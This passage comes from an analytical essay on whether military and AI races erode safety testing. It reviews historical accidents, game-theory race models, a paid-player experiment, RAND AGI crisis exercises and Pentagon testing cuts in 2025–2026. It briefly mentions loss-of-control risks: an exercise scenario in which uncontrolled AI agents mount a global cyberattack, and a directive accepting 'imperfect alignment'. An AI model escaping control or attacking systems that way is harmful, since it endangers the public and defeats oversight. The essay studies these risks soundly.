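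The American case is the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in January 1967. NASA was trying to reach the moon before the end of the decade and before the Soviet Union. The astronauts were rehearsing a launch on an unfueled rocket, so NASA had not classified the exercise as hazardous, although pure oxygen filled their sealed cabin. The review board found bad wiring, too much flammable material and poor preparation for an emergency, but did not list the moon race among the causes.

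After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no astronauts for more than 20 months, but it still got to the moon first. A long delay for safety doesn't always lose a race, though NASA could not have known in 1967 how far behind the Soviet program would fall.

### Haste in China

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that Beijing's haste has led to disasters before. They begin with Chernobyl. During the Cold War, people worried mostly about nuclear weapons, but the worst nuclear disaster happened at this power station in Soviet Ukraine, where the reactor had a flawed design, the operators made mistakes and the authorities mishandled the crisis.

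Chernobyl is an awkward example for an argument about racing. The Center for a New American Security says the arms race drew attention away from the danger, but the Soviet Union was not racing the United States to build the reactor. The accident is better evidence that carelessness and secrecy can cause a disaster without a race.

China's own history has examples that fit better. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao Zedong wanted China to overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. Peasants left crops in the fields to make steel, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and tens of millions of people starved. In a more ordinary example, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people. China had built a huge network in a few years, and government investigators blamed badly designed signaling equipment that the railway ministry had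 carelessly approved. Workers buried part of the wreckage soon after the crash, and the public was furious.

The American cases weaken the contrast with China but don't remove it. American managers also hurried, and some Americans may have hidden problems too. While an independent panel was reviewing the V-22, the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating claims that a training squadron had falsified records of its aircraft's condition. The difference is that the V-22's problems were examined in public. Within about a year of the Marana crash, Congress's auditors had published the number of missing tests, and the panel had held open meetings and recommended that the Pentagon slow production.

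This openness did not work well enough to support Drexel's argument. Another Osprey crashed eight months after Marana, before either group had reported. Even when Americans found out what had gone wrong, the people in charge did not always change what they did. GAO warned in a 2001 letter that the Pentagon habitually left testing too late, yet six years later the Pentagon did so again with the F-35.

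One important question for AI is whether engineers can report bad test results to the officials who set the deadlines. During the Great Leap Forward, telling the truth about a harvest could ruin an official. American program managers faced the smaller risk of losing their budgets, and GAO found that this was enough to make them delay difficult tests and say less about the results.

### Rushed programs that went well

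People remember most of these cases because something went wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how dangerous haste is. Suppose 80 of 100 weapons programs are rushed, and one in ten has a serious accident, whether rushed or not. Eight of the ten accidents will be in rushed programs, so anyone who studies only the accidents will see that most involved haste, even though haste did not make an accident more likely.

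The example is plausible, since GAO called late and incomplete testing a "widespread and systemic" problem at the Pentagon. But to show that haste causes accidents, Scharre would need to know how often accidents happened in programs that weren't rushed. Hindsight makes the link even harder to show. After a crash, investigators look for a test that would have prevented it, and they can usually find one because no program tests everything.

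No one holds an accident inquiry when a program rushes to beat a foreign rival and succeeds. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the moon in December, partly because of intelligence that a Soviet crew might get there first. Its Saturn V rocket had never carried people, and two engines had shut down early on the previous flight. The astronauts came home safely. If they had died, people would probably cite Apollo 8 first as an example of a race compromising safety.

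Accidents are also common in armed forces that are not rushing anything. They caused 32 percent of American service deaths from 2006 to 2020, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* puts their share at 19 percent in Iraq and 16 percent in Afghanistan. More than 5,000 service members died in accidents unrelated to war, or about 28 a month, which is nearly as many as died in all four V-22 crashes. These figures do not separate new equipment from old, so they are not evidence for or against the claim about haste. But with that many ordinary accidents, a moderate rise in deaths from badly tested AI could be hard to notice.

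Submarines are a more informative comparison, though Scharre mentions them only briefly. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, and he credits the US Navy's very low rate to strict procedures such as SUBSAFE, a program for certifying that a submarine's hull and critical systems will keep water out. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The two navies were each other's main opponents, so rivalry alone cannot explain why one had so many more accidents. Rivalry may have pushed both to take risks, but it did not stop the Americans from tightening their checks only months after the Cuban missile crisis.

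## Mathematical models and crisis exercises

The American and Soviet navies faced the same rivalry but had very different safety records, so rivalry seems to make organizations careless only under certain conditions. Game theory can help identify those conditions. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of AI races, which required them to specify things that CNAS writers usually leave vague, such as how much a country gains by skipping tests and who suffers when a system fails.

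### A race with invented numbers

A simple game with invented numbers shows how these models work. Two countries are each developing a military AI system. Each must decide whether to finish its tests or skip some of them, without knowing what the other will do. The country that comes first gets 100 points, and the other gets none. If either system causes an accident, both countries lose *D* points.

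If both countries test, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and the risk of an accident is 5 percent. If only one cuts corners, its chance of coming first rises to 80 percent, but the risk of an accident rises to 20 percent. If both cut corners, each again has a 50 percent chance of coming first, and the risk of an accident is 35 percent. A country's expected score is 100 times its chance of coming first, minus *D* times the risk of an accident.

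| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 each | 35 each |
| One cuts corners | 60 for that country, 0 for the other | 20 for that country, −40 for the other |
| Both cut corners | 15 each | −55 each |

When *D* is 100, a country does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 45 if the rival tests, and 15 instead of 0 if the rival cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners and get 15 each, although they would get 45 each if both tested. When *D* is 300, both countries test because testing is better whatever the rival does. The better choice changes at *D* = 200 because cutting corners always adds 30 points to a country's expected gain from winning and 15 percentage points to the risk of an accident, and 15 percent of 200 is 30.

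Rivalry therefore makes these countries careless only if their officials believe that the harm to them from an accident would be less than twice the benefit of winning.

Now suppose one country has such a large lead that it would come first 85 percent of the time if both behaved alike, and that cutting corners raises a country's chance of coming first by only 10 percentage points. When *D* is 100, a country that cuts corners gains 10 points and loses 15. The leader expects 80 if both test and 75 if it alone cuts corners, while the follower expects 10 and 5, so neither cuts corners. This is the simplest version of Drexel's claim that near-equality causes a race to the bottom and a decisive lead prevents one.

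A lead can also have the opposite effect. Suppose *D* is 250, so that two equal countries would both test. One then falls so far behind that it has a 5 percent chance of winning if it tests and a 45 percent chance if it rushes out something crude. It would gain 40 points by cutting corners and lose 37.5, so it cuts corners.

In all of these versions, a country's best choice is the same whatever it thinks its rival is doing. Scharre's argument is about beliefs, so it needs a different assumption. Suppose one careless system is usually enough to cause a disaster, so that the risk is 20 percent if one country cuts corners and only 25 percent if both do. When *D* is 300, testing is still better against a rival that tests, by 35 to 20, but cutting corners is better against a rival that cuts corners, by −25 to −40. Each country will now do whatever it expects the other to do. Toning down talk of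 an arms race could help a great deal in this game, though not at all in the original game with *D* at 100.

### A lead that buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

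A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its safety level is also its chance of success, so its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Undercutting the leader is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

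For example, a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, or a 50 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead would make the project completely safe. But if the effort to double the lead also doubled the enmity, the chance of disaster would still be 50 percent.

Of the published models, this one supports Drexel most strongly. In it, the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety, which addresses the worry that the United States would never use its lead to be careful. The leader does this because a disaster would hurt it too, and because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and how dangerous its AI is. American officials don't know exactly how far ahead of China they are or how dangerous their own most advanced systems are.

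Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, a value at which differences in capability matter fairly often.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
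| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team can see the others' capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows it has to take risks. When each team knows only its own capabilities, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. The number of teams also matters a great deal, and five teams with moderate enmity are slightly more dangerous than two with the maximum enmity the model allows. The report recommends building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

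The finding about information counts against Sarah Kreps's argument, in the Perry World House collection, that a more transparent race could be more stable. A later model is more favorable to her argument. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states usually take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but reduce safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races, where a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

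These results are less contradictory than they look. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the slightest advantage wins outright, so the race is as decisive as it can be. The advice for governments depends on which kind of race they are in. That advice also concerns information about capability, whereas Scharre wants governments to publicize their testing. A country can describe how it tests a drone without revealing how good the drone is.

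### A laggard that can still win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over many rounds, and each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In any round, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states.

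The state that is behind makes the most important decision, and a one-round simplification shows why. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity. If it deploys now, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *r* of causing a disaster; otherwise it loses. Deploying is better than waiting when *e*(*w* + *r*) is greater than *r*. If *r* is 10 percent and *w* is 30 percent, the state will deploy whenever enmity is above 0.25. If *w* is only 5 percent, enmity must be above 0.67. If it has no chance of winning, it will wait.

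The full model has a similar condition. Stafford and colleagues compared a tie, with both states at level 2, to a gap, with one at level 2 and the other still at level 1. The gap is more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective. When either is low, the tie is usually more dangerous. If both are low enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. These results hold for a wide range of values, but not all.

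A gap between rivals can increase the risk of disaster because a state that is behind has to use everything it knows to have any chance. In one illustration, it runs an 11 percent risk of disaster by deploying the most capable AI system it can build. A state that has caught up can get the same performance from a system it understands better, with a 1 percent risk.

Drexel thinks Beijing is hostile and uncooperative, so he would presumably rate enmity as high. If he is right, his remedy works only when the American lead is large enough to make Chinese systems ineffective. A moderate lead could be worse than equality. Export controls that turned a near-tie into a gap of a year or two might leave China with systems good enough to gamble on and more reason to do so.

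Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead. They don't recommend either as a general policy. In their model, reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely, but changing the size of the gap can make one more or less likely.

They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid using their most capable versions if those versions carry a risk of disaster above about 20 percent. If engineers cut the risk to just under 17 percent, both states deploy them at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Better testing, which Scharre hopes will reduce the danger, could therefore increase it. Higher enmity makes this problem less likely, because bitter rivals would deploy their most capable systems anyway. Sharing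 safety research is thus more likely to help between the United States and China than between friendlier countries.

The model leaves out an important kind of corner-cutting, in which a state speeds up by moving engineers from safety to capability. This cannot happen in the model because knowledge grows at a fixed rate and research costs nothing. The model is about deploying a system too early, which was also Scharre's main concern in 2021.

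### Racing to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equally placed countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting it later. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of developing AGI first.

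If its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 24. If *c* is below 24, both countries accelerate. If *c* is above 24, both can hold back, and neither would benefit from accelerating alone.

But both countries accelerating is also stable, however large *c* is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it accelerates too to improve its own chances. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize ways for each government to check what the other is doing. The stability of both accelerating depends on the assumption that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, which they list as a limitation. If a second reckless project added enough danger, a country would hold back even after its rival had accelerated, just as both countries choose to test in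 the invented game when *D* is 300.

The size of the prize matters just as much. James Fearon argued in the Perry World House collection that AGI would neither allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defense. If he is right, coming second is much less harmful than people fear. Raising *B* from 20 to 60 in the example cuts the gain from accelerating in half, to 12, and a much smaller risk of catastrophe is then enough to make restraint stable.

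In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until someone develops AGI. Let *p* be the chance that nobody does so in a given round. Suppose also that careful development earns *C* in the meantime, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, both will hold back when

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

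Suppose the part in square brackets equals 10. For cooperation to last, careful development has to earn only 1.1 more than acceleration when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but 10 more when the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation is harder when both sides think AGI is close, so governments have a reason to agree on inspections early. If they can also react to each other, the threat of accelerating in response can help keep both at the baseline, but only if they can detect cheating.

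This model supports the claim that competition lowers safety, at least while the advantage of being first is large compared with the risk. It cannot be used to test whether a lead restores safety, because neither country starts ahead.

Another RAND author, Root (2026), is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In Abraham and colleagues' game, by contrast, repetition can support cooperation.

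The possibility of sabotage also changes the value of a lead. A country that is behind could catch up by damaging the leader's project instead of cutting its own tests. The leader may then have to use its extra time on guards and secrecy. But when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, he finds that both countries could have a reason to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading.

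Competition between companies can have the same effect without a foreign rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments help in some circumstances.

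### When a lead reduces the risk

The models reach different conclusions about leads mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the trailing country. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that country can only put pressure on the leader, so a bigger lead never increases risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it can deploy a dangerous system of its own, and a bigger lead may provoke it to do so. A lead is therefore most likely to reduce risk where a crude system is useless, as with logistics software that loses track of an army's trucks, and least likely to for something like Scharre's cyber tool.

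The effect of a developer's lead also depends on which rival it is ahead of. Each American developer has American rivals as well as Chinese ones, and Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning can be applied to each rival separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is 0.05 ahead of another American company, with enmity of 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese company, with enmity of 0.8. Competition with the American company limits the developer's safety to 0.25, while competition with the Chinese company alone would allow 0.5. Doubling the lead over the Chinese company would make no difference, because the American rival would still hold safety to 0.25. A government could change this by merging the American projects or by making all of them meet the same standard.

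The models show what follows from different assumptions about enmity, the value of coming first and the chance of winning by skipping tests. Nobody has measured these, so the models don't show which assumptions fit the United States and China. They are also poor evidence that competition lowers safety, because they generally rest on the assumption that safety reduces speed or performance. Scharre thinks reliable systems are an advantage in the long run. If he is right, a country that neglects safety may gain very little and might even fall behind. Abraham and colleagues accept that this could happen if small accidents caused the kind of public backlash that Egan and colleagues fear.

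### An experiment with paid players

Experiments can at least show how people behave when they face these choices. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and had them play companies racing in pairs. The game resembles a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers that ignore safety procedures move faster but may suffer a setback.

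In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they were tied.

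A player who won or tied could then lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group. For example, a winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions, but the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race either.

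The result in the paper's title comes from later analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles Scharre's account of rivals responding to each other's haste, but the players saw exactly what their opponents had done, while a military usually has to guess how thoroughly its rival tests.

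The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly higher for leaders. The researchers caution that these are associations, since every choice depended on the whole history of the game.

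Fernández Domingos and Han cite older experiments on contests, which similarly found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. Those findings make it more plausible that a side that is behind will act recklessly. However, the participants were playing for modest sums, while a general also has to consider staff, rules and a career.

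The race experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone, because every player had a rival and no comparison group played the same game without one. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own winnings and could not hurt their opponents, whereas an accident with a military AI system might start a war.

To explain the results, the researchers built a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the opponent, and starting Unsafe and then copying the opponent. When players in the model reliably imitate whatever earns more, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at a maximum risk of 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90 percent. Real players behaved much the same at both levels. The model matched them best when the researchers weakened imitation and added more random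 behavior, so much of what people did in this race may have had little to do with strategy.

### Officials in an imagined crisis

Crisis exercises give people who know the subject more realistic decisions to make, but the results are harder to interpret. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the future of AI that academics have been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project supports fears of runaway competition leading to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years and concluded that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

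Facilitators who have watched dozens of games may notice patterns that a formal model would miss. But they may also remember the dramatic games best, and players can only respond to the scenario the designers give them. If the rules reward speed, some players will hurry, but that is weak evidence of how strongly the real world rewards speed.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are closer to the decisions that CNAS writers discuss. Participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. RAND gives them a crisis and proposals from their fictional staffs. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group then recommends what the president should do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of these simulations.

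*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about racing. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants have to judge whether either claim is believable and what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first.

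The participants' disagreements were much like the differences between the models. People who thought the first country would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. People who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, they were arguing about the sizes of *A* − *B* and *c*.

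This is some of the best evidence here for Scharre's view that beliefs about a race affect how careful officials are. It is limited, because bypassing normal procedures differs from skipping a safety test. When participants discussed how to help American companies, they often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation. Predd and colleagues also did not randomly assign beliefs to participants. Someone who already favored a tough policy toward China might have been quicker to believe that AGI would be decisive.

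Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. That is sensible, since much depends on the answer in the models. Their wish also suggests that officials in a real crisis might have to choose between racing and restraint before they knew whether the advantage would last.

Other exercises in the series begin with an accident instead of a race. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of an exercise in which uncontrolled AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic. The participants were 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. These exercises can reveal gaps in the government's plans, but the accident is part of the script, so they are not evidence about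 how often competition causes accidents.

Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes the exercises as a growing body of evidence about the human side of AGI policy. They could provide better evidence for the argument about racing if RAND ran the same scenario with and without the Chinese program and compared how much testing participants demanded of the American company. RAND also scripts China's decision to launch the program. Participants advise an American president, and nobody has to decide whether a Chinese developer should respond by cutting its own tests.

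## Military testing in the United States and China since 2025

RAND's exercises could not show whether fear of China makes officials skip tests. The Pentagon's actions since then provide better evidence. It has cut its independent testing office and ordered its staff to field AI faster, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth explained both decisions in writing. Outsiders can compare his reasons with Scharre's prediction that armed forces will shorten their checks if they believe they are in a race. They have much less evidence about China.

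### The "speed wins" directive

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

He ordered the department's AI office to arrange with companies to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Users of seven "pace-setting projects" had to give a first demonstration within six months. One of the projects develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

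Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification", but he did not name any test to drop. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among those policies, though he may have meant that officials should remove whatever delays the tests. Some kinds of testing may increase, since one project is meant to improve simulation and another has elite units try out new ways of fighting with AI.

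To measure success, Hegseth requires the AI office to track how quickly the projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission impact. He did not ask for a separate count of failures. A team that spends three extra months on tests will immediately look slow, and nobody will see the failures it prevented.

Hegseth also did not define "alignment", so it is unclear what he meant by it. Withers, Kim and Chiu note in their working paper for CNAS that the Pentagon AI office's own glossary defines the term more broadly than they do, as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values. Hegseth may not have been thinking of systems that escape control. Either way, an official who has to choose between fielding a doubtful system and waiting now knows that Hegseth would rather risk fielding it.

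Hegseth's strategy comes closer than any other document so far to showing that officials cut tests because of a rival, because in it he cites a race and creates a board to waive requirements. The board's waivers would show whether it has used that power on tests, but Hegseth did not order it to publish them.

He also never mentions China. He writes about "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", the phrase Scharre wanted officials to avoid, but says that innovation by American companies fuels the race. If so, the Pentagon would feel some of the same pressure even if Chinese AI stopped advancing.

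### Cuts to the testing office

Seven months earlier, Hegseth had made a larger change to American testing that affected weapons of every kind. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The armed services run most of their own trials. The office oversees those trials and reports independently to the defense secretary and Congress.

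The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth's order of May 27, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Managers had seven days to send dismissal notices and end outside analysts' contracts. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work affected the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

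GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian positions before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
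| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of these positions within weeks, and by January it had regained a quarter of those it lost. Other sources give different counts of its earlier size. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, 82 of them civilians. A letter from Democrats in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO in reporting that authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30.

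The office also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. Excluding the front office and the unassigned post, it had 3.7 programs per civilian before the order and 4.7 in January 2026. Had it still overseen 265 programs, the January figure would have been more than seven.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. Ending the analysts' contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO did find that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

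These cuts are to independent oversight, so the services may still be running as many trials as before. But program managers have reasons to avoid bad results, as GAO found when it examined the V-22, so an outside check matters most when they are under pressure to hurry. Two former directors of the office wrote in War on the Rocks (2025) that speeding up innovation while cutting oversight could give troops "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

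### New rules with few people to apply them

While the Pentagon cut testers, Congress and the White House added requirements for testing AI. The defense law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump told security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test it rigorously. He gave them 120 days to submit standard test methods and asked for plans for an AI test range.

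Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version then in force, sets out guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. It requires senior officials to approve some weapons. An update could weaken the policy, although the deputy secretary could already waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported.

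Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was not very worried about another one. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast to think through the consequences.

A bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would write the review process and criteria for testing into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Putting the review into law could matter a great deal, because Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in law. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense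 Authorization*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

The bill would make the testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, Liang notes. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* identifies a lack of proper evaluation and benchmarks as the core problem in adopting AI quickly.

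The 30-day target makes this shortage worse. Unless a company gives the Pentagon early access, testers have at most a month to examine a model before troops start using it, and the next model may arrive a few months later. Even if the Pentagon cancels no tests, it could meet every deadline and still know very little about the models it fields.

### Where China appears in the reasons

A more recent order shows how the Pentagon can discourage delay without abolishing a check. In a memo dated November 5, 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Lawyers still have to review the equipment, but the record gives officials a reason to approve requests.

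The table compares the reasons officials gave for these changes.

| Change | Main reason given | Rivalry with China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office cut, May 2025 | Efficiency and faster deployment | Absent |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | A race for military AI "dominance" | Rivalry stated, China not named |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Earlier rules slowed adoption while competitors advanced | Rivalry stated, China not named |
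| Counter-drone memo, November 2026 | Drones flying over American bases | Absent, despite some fear of foreign spying |

Hegseth's reasons for cutting the testing office were mostly domestic. The Pentagon later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the review, according to the letter from her office. A press statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* mentioned reestablishing deterrence, which implies an adversary, without naming one. Officials do not seem to have added China as a justification afterward. Trump's complaint about competitors came a year later and was about AI adoption, not the testing office.

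Trump wrote that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In Scharre's account, this kind of belief leads a government to cut corners. Trump responded by ordering both faster adoption and better tests.

No public investigation has traced an accident to any of these changes. In the first days of its war with Iran in 2026, the United States mistakenly bombed a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility. American forces were using AI to help choose targets, but NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data. It would take an inquiry to find out whether AI selected the school and whether better testing would have led anyone to check how old the data was.

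The lack of a known accident is only slightly reassuring. Eighteen months is a short time for a weapon to go through a weakened review, reach combat and fail, and armed forces keep many failures secret. The public may also hear less about failures because, according to Senator Warren's office, the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026.

### What outsiders know about Chinese testing

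China has published nothing comparable to GAO's audit or Hegseth's memos, so outsiders have to rely on purchasing notices, journal articles and conversations with officers.

The notices are the strongest evidence. Many of the AI requests that Probasco and colleagues read had deadlines of three to six months, which would leave little time for long trials. But the deadlines don't show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) skips such trials, because a supplier may deliver a prototype in four months and the PLA may then test it for two years. The notices also don't show whether the PLA used to test more, which we would need to know to say that it is cutting corners.

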